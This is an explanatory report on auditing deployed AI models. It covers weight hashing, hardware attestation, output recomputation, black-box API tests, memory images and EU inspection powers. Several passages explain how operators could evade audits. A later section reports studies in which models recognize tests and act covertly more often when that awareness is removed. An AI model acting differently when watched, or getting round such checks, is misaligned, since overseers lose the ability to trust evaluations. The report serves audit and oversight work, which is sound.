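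Hashing each tensor separately solves part of the problem. A *Merkle tree* hashes the digests of small blocks in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until one *root* digest remains. If the root is wrong, the inspector can follow the tree down to the block that differs. Gan and Ghodsi's tool, Sentry, does this hashing on the GPU, where PyTorch scatters a model's layers around memory. Its fastest version looks up each tensor's address and hashes the tensor in place. In tests on models with up to 1.6 billion weights, this was 11 to 269 times as fast as hashing on a CPU, depending on the model and the hash function. The tool gets the addresses from PyTorch, so it wouldn't work on a bare memory image.

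Sentry also offers a *lattice hash*, which adds up the digests of numbered blocks, so the sums for two sets of blocks add up to the sum for both together. In principle, two GPUs that split a model between them could each hash their own part and add the results, as long as the reference digest uses the same blocks.

### Repeating the conversion

If conversion has changed the bytes, the auditor can apply the same conversion to the approved file and hash the result. This works only if the conversion gives exactly the same bytes every time. Quantizing a weight of 0.4973 gives the integer 50 with a scaling factor of 0.01, but 63 with a factor of 1/127. Both factors are reasonable choices, but they produce different digests.

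Documentation of a conversion would have to specify the digest of the original file, the exact version and settings of the compiler or serving engine, and the target chip. For quantization, it would need to include the number format, the rounding rule, how many weights share a scaling factor, and any sample data used to choose those factors. It would also need to include the precision used for folding constants, where each matrix is split between GPUs, the order in which the numbers are stored, and any padding. If the compiler tries several layouts and keeps the fastest, the documentation would also have to record which one it kept.

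The auditor would have to repeat this work after every update, because each round of fine-tuning or quantization requires a new measurement and a new signature (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025, *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*).

### Spot checks

Spoczynski and Melara estimate that hashing a 100-gigabyte model on a CPU can take several minutes. An inspector in a hurry could compare a random sample of blocks with the reference instead. If a share $d$ of the blocks differ, the chance that $n$ random samples include at least one of them is

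$$1-(1-d)^n$$

If 1% of blocks differ, an inspector who samples 300 blocks has a 95% chance of finding a difference. If only one block in a million differs, that chance falls to about 0.03%, and the inspector would need to sample about 3 million blocks to reach 95%.

Spot checks are good at finding ordinary fine-tuning, which changes weights throughout the model. Of the fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B that Gao and colleagues studied, the one closest to the original differed in 18.4% of its memory, so fifteen random samples would reveal a difference with 95% probability. A deliberate edit to a few weights is much harder to find this way. A model with 140 gigabytes of weights has about 34 million 4-kilobyte blocks, each holding 2,048 weights in bfloat16, and the edit might fall within just one of them.

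These probabilities also hold only if the samples come from the memory the model is using. An operator could keep the approved file on disk, answer every sampling request from it, and serve users a different model. Hashing the whole model has the same weakness if the operator's own software does the hashing.

### Attestation on the processor

*Attestation* avoids this problem by having the hardware produce the statement. It is part of *confidential computing*, in which a processor runs a virtual machine in memory that it encrypts with keys the operator doesn't have. When the virtual machine starts, the processor hashes the machine's initial contents, and it later signs the hash with a key protected by the hardware. The signed statement includes a new random number supplied by the person checking, so the operator can't reuse an old statement.

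The digests on this side cover software. For one setup, on AMD processors in Microsoft's cloud, Cohere says they cover the firmware, the boot sequence, the operating system's kernel and read-only files, and a policy that limits which programs can run.

The server reads the weights from disk after it starts, so they are not among the initial contents. Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells confidential computing for AI, closes most of this gap with a Merkle tree over the model's files. The tree's root digest goes into the kernel's startup command, which the processor measures. The kernel checks each block against the tree as the serving engine reads it, and returns an error if the block doesn't match. A signed statement about the startup command therefore also covers weights that the machine hasn't loaded yet.

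Tinfoil's own measurements found that the tree adds about 0.8% to the size of the files and makes loading a model from a fast disk take about 80% longer, but doesn't slow down answers to users. Anyone can rebuild the tree for a public model and compare roots. If the weights are secret, users can still confirm that the root hasn't changed since they last checked.

Tinfoil's check ends once the weights are in GPU memory, so it wouldn't detect a bit that flipped there later. Spoczynski and Melara propose moving the hashing onto the GPU, to leave no gap between checking the weights and using them. Their software can already do the hashing, but they leave hardware attestation of the result to future machines.

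Other designs extend the signed statement beyond loading. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) hashes the weights once at startup and binds the digest, the input and the system prompt to each answer. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) signs statements about operations such as fine-tuning and quantization, with less than 11% overhead for common operations.

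### Attestation on the GPU

A large model also needs a GPU that the processor can trust. NVIDIA publishes few details of how its GPUs establish that trust, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues reconstructed the process in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) by intercepting messages between the software and an H100.

NVIDIA gives each GPU a unique secret key during manufacture. At startup, the GPU combines this key with measurements of its firmware to produce a second key, which it uses to sign its reports. A program in the protected virtual machine follows a chain of five certificates from the second key back to NVIDIA and checks with NVIDIA whether any of them have been revoked. The GPU then sends a signed report with 64 records, each containing the hash of a component such as a piece of firmware or a configuration setting. The program compares these hashes with reference values from NVIDIA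 and rejects the GPU if any of them don't match.

The result shows that the GPU is genuine and in an approved state. To connect the GPU to a particular model, the checker has to combine the GPU's report, the processor's statement about the software, and a digest of the weights.

All this depends on trusting the companies that make the processor and GPU, along with their firmware and secret keys. The checker also has to trust that the measured software uses the weights it loads, since a program could load the approved model and then run a different one. Someone has to inspect that software, or at least publish it so others can.

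Physical attacks are a more serious concern, because the party under inspection often owns the machine. Gu and colleagues exclude the most sophisticated ones, such as opening the chip package, and Chantasantitam and colleagues exclude attacks that intercept signals between the processor and its memory. But interception works on current hardware. Researchers used it to extract signing keys from fully updated Intel servers, then ran GPU work outside the protected environment while still passing NVIDIA's checks. A signed statement is therefore good evidence when the threat is a dishonest administrator working remotely, but weaker evidence when the operator has the skill and motive to tamper with the hardware.

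### Protection against thieves and inspectors

Confidential computing exists mainly to keep data secret from whoever runs the machine. On an H100, a firewall prevents the host from reading the protected part of GPU memory, although *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) notes that the memory isn't encrypted. NVIDIA's next generation, Blackwell, encrypts this memory. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) lists weights, activations, prompts and the key-value cache among the data protected throughout.

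The same protection stops an inspector from copying the memory from outside, which AiP requires. Anthropic explains in a paper on confidential inference that protected environments disable debugging features such as breakpoints and traces, making it impossible to monitor execution. To deter theft, Jain and colleagues break up the weights and shuffle their physical layout in GPU memory, which would also remove the regular patterns that help an inspector find them.

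An outside inspector therefore has to either rely on the signed statement or have their program placed inside the protected environment before the environment starts. Tinfoil (2026) calls the second option a "verifiable clean room". The inspector supplies a test, the developer supplies the weights, both agree on the software, and only the results leave the environment.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth et al., 2025) describes a prototype that can quantize a model and sign a statement linking the original's digest to the quantized version's, so that nobody else has to repeat the conversion. The prototype then runs the audit and signs the result together with the digests of the model, test code and test data. When a user later sends a prompt, the protected server loads the model only if its digest matches that of the audited model.

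The prototype ran on CPUs, where a 4-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B produced 1.84 tokens per second at $5.80 per 100,000 tokens. The 16-bit model on an ordinary GPU produced 202 tokens per second at $0.12 per 100,000 tokens. Schnabl and colleagues expect a version on confidential GPUs to cost perhaps five times as much as normal.

They also suggest that a developer could deploy the full model and treat the audit of its quantized version as a valid approximation. This is doubtful, because the signed link proves where the quantized model came from but doesn't show that the two models behave alike. The quantized model scored 51.4% on a test of general knowledge and the 16-bit model scored 58.9%, though a difference in context size accounts for some of the gap.

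### Weight snapshots

Attestation at startup only shows what was loaded at that moment. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that AI chips keep a record of the weights they hold over time, so that governments can verify that nobody has trained a large model in breach of an agreement.

A chip's firmware would briefly pause the chip at random moments, copy the weights in its memory to the operator's storage, and hash them. The chip would keep the hash where only the firmware can write, or sign it and send it to a server the inspector trusts. An inspector could later ask the operator for the stored copy and check that it produces the same hash. The timing must be random because an operator who knew when the next snapshot was due could swap in other weights just beforehand.

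Inspectors would visit only a sample of chips. Suppose a share $x$ of an operator's chips took part in a forbidden training run, each chip saves $f$ snapshots a day on average, and both the run and the inspection period last $T$ days. In this simple case, the number of chips an inspector must check to catch the run with probability $p$ is

$$s\ge\frac{\log(1-p)}{\log\left(1-x\,(1-e^{-fT})\right)}$$

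A chip that saves a snapshot every ten days on average has a 95% chance of saving at least one in 30 days. If a tenth of the chips took part in a training run, checking 24 chips would catch it with 90% probability. Smaller runs take many more inspections to catch. For an operator with 100,000 H100s, Shavit calculates that catching a run of $1.27\times10^{26}$ operations would take about 60 inspections a year, while catching one of $5.76\times10^{23}$ would take about 13,300.

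The firmware also needs the location of the weights in memory, which varies between programs. Shavit suggests saving the operator's claim about this location along with the compiled code, so that an inspector can check the claim against the code. Another option is to require approval of the code before it runs. Shavit assumes that someone with unlimited access to a chip can defeat its protections, so inspectors would also look for physical damage.

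The proposal is mainly about training, but Shavit considers a deployed model particularly easy to check. Its weights normally stay fixed, so an inspector could compare a snapshot with the matching slice of an approved model.

Later work has developed the idea but has not produced a working system. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates weight logging on chips as moderately feasible and estimates that it would take one to five years to develop. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) discusses how chips could store signed records or share them periodically. It also warns against trusting the files that enter and leave a computing cluster, because an operator could hide the real model inside data that looks harmless.

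### Recomputing a sample of the answers

An inspector who can't examine the machine can check its outputs instead. In theory, the operator could supply a mathematical proof that an answer came from particular weights. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) estimates that one such method would take 23 days to prove a 2,000-token answer from a model with 13 billion weights, and 18 days to check the proof. Newer software can prove 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2 and 86 for Gemma 3, which is still far slower than the models normally run.

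Ong and colleagues' own method, TOPLOC, gives up mathematical certainty for speed. Every 32 tokens, the operator records the 128 largest values in the model's last hidden layer and packs them into 258 bytes. TOPLOC uses the largest values because rounding affects them least. The inspector runs the same text through a trusted copy of the model and compares the values. This is faster than generating the text because the copy can process all the tokens at once.

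For models running in bfloat16, the inspector rejects the record if more than 38 of the 128 values have the wrong exponent, or if the fractions differ too much. Honest runs on different GPUs and with different attention kernels had at most 28 wrong exponents. Secretly adding instructions to the prompt produced at least 67, and using a different model at least 125. TOPLOC made no errors in these tests, but Ong and colleagues chose the limits after analyzing some of the same results, so the error rate on new systems could be higher. They also say that 8-bit inference is hard to distinguish from bfloat16, and that slight fine-tuning is even harder to detect.

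*INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes the use of TOPLOC in a project that paid strangers to generate text on their computers. The project's validators can check a random sample of batches and penalize failures, which gives the computers' owners a reason to be honest about every batch.

A dishonest operator can pass TOPLOC by writing an answer with a model that needs less compute, then running the finished text through the approved model to get the right values. *DiFR* addresses this by also checking the choice of tokens. Many serving engines choose a token by adding random noise to each candidate's score and taking the highest total. If the operator and the inspector use the same random seed, they add the same noise and should nearly always choose the same token. In the tests, they did so more than 98% of the time.

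When the inspector's token differs from the operator's, the size of the gap between their totals matters. Suppose the inspector calculates totals of 2.10 and 2.08 for two tokens, and the operator's model chose the second. A gap of 0.02 could easily come from rounding. If the operator's token had a total of only 0.90, the gap would be 1.20, and many gaps of that size would suggest a different model or different settings.

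With 300 tokens, this method scored above 0.999 out of 1 at distinguishing 4-bit models from correctly declared ones, with false alarms limited to 1%. Detecting an 8-bit key-value cache usually took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. The method was less reliable when the operator and the inspector had different GPUs, and for one mixture-of-experts model it then failed to detect an increase in the randomness setting from 1.0 to 1.1. A second version, which compares compressed activations, needed only two tokens to detect 4-bit weights. However, it requires the operator to record the activations, and it doesn't check how the output tokens were sampled.

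Both TOPLOC and DiFR require a trusted copy of the weights, and they verify only the answers that the inspector samples. An operator who could recognize the inspector's requests could use the approved model only for those requests.

### Testing an API from its text

A customer who sees only a model's answers can check whether they came from the claimed model if it is open-weight, by comparing them with answers from a local copy. The comparison is statistical because an honest provider may use settings the customer doesn't know, and a dishonest one may send only some requests to a cheaper model.

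*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that *model equality testing*, an early test that compares a provider's answers with a reference sample, failed when the provider mixed in answers from another model. With 20% of the answers coming from that model, the test raised an alarm about 5% of the time, no more often than for an honest provider. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) proposes a test designed for such mixing. It ranks each of the provider's answers against many generated locally, and the ranks should be evenly spread if the models are the same.

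*API-TAIL* (2026) compares both tests with a new one under the same range of honest settings. With 200 requests and short answers, neither older test ever detected a provider that replaced 10% of the answers. The new test measures how surprising each answer is to a local copy of the claimed model:

$$z=\frac{\text{actual surprise}-\text{expected surprise}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

If an answer's total surprise is 100, the expected total is 80, and the standard deviation is 5, then the answer's score $z$ is 4. An honest provider with unusual settings shifts all the scores together, so the test first adjusts the local copy's randomness until the scores balance around zero. It then counts the answers that still score above 3 and raises an alarm if there are more than honest settings would produce.

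The results depend heavily on the substitute. These are for 200 ordinary requests, with 10% of the answers coming from another model.

| Claimed model | Substitute | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash | 99% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from an outside provider | 69% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer | 0% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 100% |

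In the fourth row, the test detected only 7% of cases when the older model supplied a quarter of the answers. This is a serious gap because an older release from the same family is a likely substitute.

The highest false alarm rate among the 26 honest services in the main test was 6.9%. At that rate, monthly testing would produce slightly less than one false alarm a year. The test costs under $0.16 in fees for 200 requests, so a customer can repeat it before accusing a provider. But it counts providers that use 8-bit weights as honest, so passing it doesn't show that a provider is running the exact weights an auditor approved.

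## What access an audit needs

The form of access an auditor needs depends on the question. An auditor might want to confirm which model a provider runs, check whether the model has a backdoor, or find out what it was processing just before an accident.

| Question | Outputs only | Activations | Weights, graph and code | Compiled program | Memory image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How does the model respond to a chosen input? | Yes | Yes, if the auditor can choose the input | Yes, by running it | Yes, by running it | After rebuilding the model |
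| What does it compute along the way? | No | Yes, in the recorded layers | Yes | Yes, with a debugger | After rebuilding the model |
| Does it have a backdoor? | Only if a test happens to set it off | Sometimes | Best chance, but no guarantee | After decompiling, with the same limits | After rebuilding, with the same limits |
| Is it the model that serves users? | Sometimes, by statistics | Usually, with a trusted copy of the weights | No | Only if the copy came from the serving machine | Usually, at the moment of copying |
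| What was it processing before an incident? | Only if someone kept logs | Only if someone was recording | No | No | Sometimes, in part |

Weights, graph and code give the best answers to the first three questions. Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that someone with the weights can also produce whatever a person with weaker access to the trained model would see. But a file on an auditor's computer has no connection to the machine that serves users, so the auditor can't use it to answer the last two. A memory image comes from that machine, but the auditor has to work out what the bytes are before using them.

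None of these forms explains why a developer made a particular choice. Cen and Alur note that much of US law considers intent. An auditor who needs to establish intent has to look at records of the development process.

### Approving a model before release

Suppose a company wants an outside auditor to approve a chatbot before release and will supply whatever the auditor asks for. The auditor asks for the weights, the code, and the settings planned for the public service, including the number formats. The auditor first sends the model harmful requests under those settings, since a lower-precision cache alone can change which ones it refuses. The auditor then reads activations for signs that the model recognizes it is being tested, and trains a copy a little further to see whether harmful abilities return. The auditor also records a digest of the approved file and the steps for converting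 it, so that someone can later check the servers against them.

A memory image would add very little here, because the company has already labeled every tensor. Lack of time is more likely to be the problem. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, treats 20 business days as the minimum for most evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had one week. During a longer audit, though, the company may keep changing the model and release a different version from the one it submitted.

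### The case for white-box audits

Few outside auditors get this much access, and researchers disagree about how much they need. Stephen Casper and colleagues made the first full case for white-box audits in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. When the paper appeared in January 2024, every publicly known outside audit of a leading model had been black-box.

Part of the case for white-box access is that a finite number of queries can reveal a fault but can't rule one out. Much of the rest is that gradients help an auditor find faults faster. For the toy network at (5, 2), the gradients for the two inputs are 1 and -1, so raising the first number or lowering the second raises the output. A black-box tester can estimate these gradients by changing one input at a time, which takes two extra queries. For a color picture of 256 by 256 pixels, this takes 196,608 extra queries,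 while a white-box auditor gets every gradient from one backward pass through the network.

More sophisticated black-box methods need fewer queries, but Casper and colleagues observe that many of them rely indirectly on white-box methods. Some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were found by running a white-box method on an open model and then trying the result on the closed models.

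Text is harder to attack with gradients because a word can't change by a tiny amount. A white-box auditor can instead change the model's activations to look for internal states that make it misbehave. The auditor can also test the model separately from its safety filters. A black-box tester who gets a refusal may not be able to tell whether the model or a filter produced it.

Interpretability offers another kind of evidence. Casper and colleagues imagine an auditor who suspects that a model adjusts its answers to please conservative or liberal users. If a classifier can't predict from the model's activations whether the user is conservative or liberal, the model probably isn't adjusting its answers. This would be better evidence than a few hundred even-handed answers, though a classifier can miss information that the model stores in an unexpected form.

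Cen and Alur defend black-box access as the minimum that every auditor should have. They argue that the same training data or architecture can produce many different models, so studying either one doesn't establish how the finished model behaves, whereas the model's answers do. The same black-box test also works on models with different architectures, costs less to repeat, and reveals fewer secrets. These are good reasons to insist on black-box access, but they don't show that it is enough, and Cen and Alur agree that sometimes it isn't.

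AI models can now often tell when someone is testing them, so their answers in a black-box audit may not match their behavior in practice. This weakens an earlier claim that such a match is certain, whereas a company's hiring staff could hide their real preferences from an auditor. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment on OpenAI's o3 model. When researchers removed thoughts about being tested from the model's written reasoning, the rate at which it acted covertly rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such thoughts, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%.

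A model may also recognize a test without saying so in its written reasoning. In Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, tools that read activations found unspoken awareness of being tested at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% in the written reasoning. Both this finding and the o3 experiment required more than ordinary black-box access. Apollo Research tests models for AI companies and has an interest in getting more access, but the o3 figures are direct evidence that a test can make a model look safer than it is.

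The main objection to white-box audits is that auditors could leak the model. They might need little access to do so. In the toy network, the sums before ReLU are 1 and -1 for the input (1, 0) and -1 and 1 for the input (0, 1), and these four numbers are all of the first-layer weights. Casper and colleagues accept that some requests would allow this kind of reconstruction, and they suggest a process for settling disputes over them. Auditors could also write their tests using a mock model and have them run on the real one, or work at the developer's offices, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency's more than 300 inspectors visit nuclear sites.

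Companies have begun to give evaluators some of this access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, companies gave METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, access to their most capable internal models and the models' raw reasoning. They also shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI, and approved which of those details METR could publish. Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to also get activations by default whenever there is reason to suspect that a model recognizes tests.

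### Investigating an accident without the developer

Suppose a delivery drone injures someone, and its maker has gone out of business. The drone still has power, but the maker encrypted the stored model file, so the investigator can't load it on another machine. Showing the drone pictures might reproduce the fault but could easily miss a backdoor, as the black-box method did in the AiP experiment.

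The drone has already decrypted the model to run it, so the investigator should keep the drone powered and cut its network connection to prevent anyone from updating or wiping it. The investigator should also save the model's outputs for some test pictures, because these will be the best check on a rebuilt model. The next step is to copy both main memory and GPU memory, rebuild the model, and search it for backdoors. The copy might also include a picture the network was processing, though after a few minutes that picture would probably show the ground where the drone fell.

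If the crash cut the drone's power, the contents of its memory are almost certainly gone. Oygenblik and colleagues explain that Zen also assumes a common framework, a known operating system and GPU, an undamaged memory image, and no hardware encryption of memory. If the drone doesn't meet these conditions, the investigator may need keys or documents from the maker's former staff or suppliers, and perhaps a court order to get them. An investigator examining a chatbot in a data center has the further problem of not having the machine.

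### The argument for access to memory

The drone suggests a more general argument:

1. An audit should describe the model that people actually use.
2. That model may differ from the one the developer submitted.
3. A memory image is the most direct evidence of which model ran.
4. An auditor therefore needs memory images.

Some audits have other aims, such as checking how a company develops its models. People also use a whole system that includes filters and hidden instructions, so the weights in memory are only part of what affects them. But an approval that applies only to a submitted file gives users very little information, and the first premise holds for most audits that aim to protect users.

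There is plenty of evidence that a running model can differ from the one that was tested. Operators compile and quantize models after testing, serving engines have bugs, and companies update their products. Preventing these differences may be easier than having an auditor look for them in memory. Attestation is one way to do this, and supervised loading is a simpler one. In supervised loading, an inspector hashes the approved file, watches the operator convert and load it, then seals the machine and returns whenever it restarts. This would suit a medical device that runs one model for a year, but not a chatbot company with thousands of servers that restart at all hours.

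The third premise is the weakest. A memory image may include weights from a model that the server has stopped using. If the operator's own software makes the image, the auditor has to trust that software, so a signed digest from the hardware may be better evidence. An image also covers only a single moment. If an operator secretly runs another model 5% of the time, an auditor who takes one image at a random moment has a 5% chance of catching it, and needs 59 such images for a 95% chance. These figures assume the operator doesn't know when the images will be taken.

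The argument does support the weaker conclusion that an auditor of a deployed model needs evidence from the machine that runs it. If the operator cooperates and has planned ahead, a signed digest can provide this evidence with much less risk than a memory image. Memory images are most useful when nobody planned ahead, or when a model keeps learning and no approved file can match it.

### Trade secrets and private conversations

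A memory image exposes far more than most auditors need. Zen rebuilt working models from memory images, so a thief with the same images could rebuild them too. An auditor who works through an API or at the developer's offices doesn't need to take a copy of the weights.

Memory can also contain users' conversations, including deleted ones. To test the phone tool ORISA, Xu and colleagues fed the models invented project notes that included a contact's email address and a PIN. Each conversation ran to more than 1,000 tokens, but the models could use only the latest 256 or 512. After the team deleted the chats in the apps, ORISA recovered from the memory image all the tokens within that limit and an average of 38% of the older ones, which the models could no longer use.

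The team also loaded the recovered key-value cache into a new session on another computer and questioned the model about the deleted chat. Xu and colleagues regard the answers as credible evidence. That description seems too strong for any answer that goes beyond the recovered tokens, because the model generates it anew and could fabricate details. The method also has practical limits, since the team copied the apps' memory while they were still running and had administrator access to the phone.

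ORISA is for criminal investigators, who want the conversations. An auditor who copied the same memory to check the app's model would get the conversations by accident. Copying a server's memory would expose far more of them, because one cache serves many people. With 32 layers like the one in the vLLM example, the key-value cache takes up 131,072 bytes per token, so a full 40-gigabyte cache would hold about 305,000 tokens, or 305 conversations of 1,000 tokens each.

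Cen and Alur note that EU regulators must handle personal data only as far as is necessary and proportionate. An auditor could copy only the weights, but would need the framework's records to tell which memory pages contain them, and someone would have to check that the copying program skips everything else. A program that hashes the weights on the machine and outputs only the digests would expose even less.

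### What EU law allows

In the EU, access to a model no longer depends entirely on the developer's goodwill. The main power is Article 92 of the AI Act (European Commission, *Article 92* page, text as of July 2026). It lets the AI Office, part of the Commission, evaluate a general-purpose model, such as the language model behind a chatbot. The Office can do this when a provider's documents aren't enough to judge whether it complies with the Act, or to investigate large-scale risks from the most capable models. The Commission can request access through APIs or "further appropriate technical means and tools", including source code. It must give its reasons and a deadline.

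That wording leaves open whether evaluators can look inside a running system. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) is more specific. The access it allows may include the weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to "inspect and modify the system state" while someone interacts with the model. Evaluators can get as much access as the provider's own employees have. The Commission can also require the provider to stop logging evaluators' activity, which would make it harder for the provider to recognize the tests and prepare for them.

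EU law therefore extends to the running system. The regulation doesn't mention memory images, but its list is open-ended, and copying memory is one way to inspect a system's state. Any access must be appropriate to the aims of the evaluation. In most cases, weights or activations would probably serve those aims while exposing less of users' data. Article 92 would not cover the drone's network, which only recognizes objects in pictures and so is not a general-purpose model.

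Enforcement under these powers began on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* page gives 10 August as the implementing regulation's start date. Two weeks later, the AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Commission does not appear to have published any order for access to a model.

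The European Commission is also still working out what good access looks like. Its *Call for participants*, from 27 November 2026, invites experts to a January workshop on "embedded evaluations", in which outsiders work with a company's models, staff and documents much as an employee would. Questions for the workshop include whether evaluators should see internal-only models and deployment logs, how long they should stay, and how to resolve disputes over the scope of their work.

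The Code of Practice separately requires companies to give "appropriate" access to the outside evaluators they bring in themselves, which can mean best practice, the state of the art, or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues suggest that these three standards correspond to black-, grey- and white-box access, so black-box access might be enough for a minor update. Apollo Research points out that the code already includes activations and gradients, where appropriate, in adequate access for a company's own evaluators, and argues that outside evaluators should get the same.

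### Powers under other laws

Many other laws require audits or assessments without saying how closely anyone may inspect the model. Cen and Alur surveyed several of them in 2024. The EU's Digital Services Act requires yearly independent audits of the largest online platforms and search engines, and gives researchers special access to data and systems. Canada's rules for automated decisions by federal bodies rely on a questionnaire with 51 questions about risk and 34 about reducing it. New York City requires a yearly bias audit of hiring software. The auditor normally works from records of past use, and the rules don't specify how to get access to the algorithm.

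Article 58 of the GDPR, the EU's main privacy law, lets data protection authorities access a company's premises and data-processing equipment, which could include a server that runs a model. But these authorities' job is to protect personal data, so this power probably wouldn't cover a general search for backdoors.
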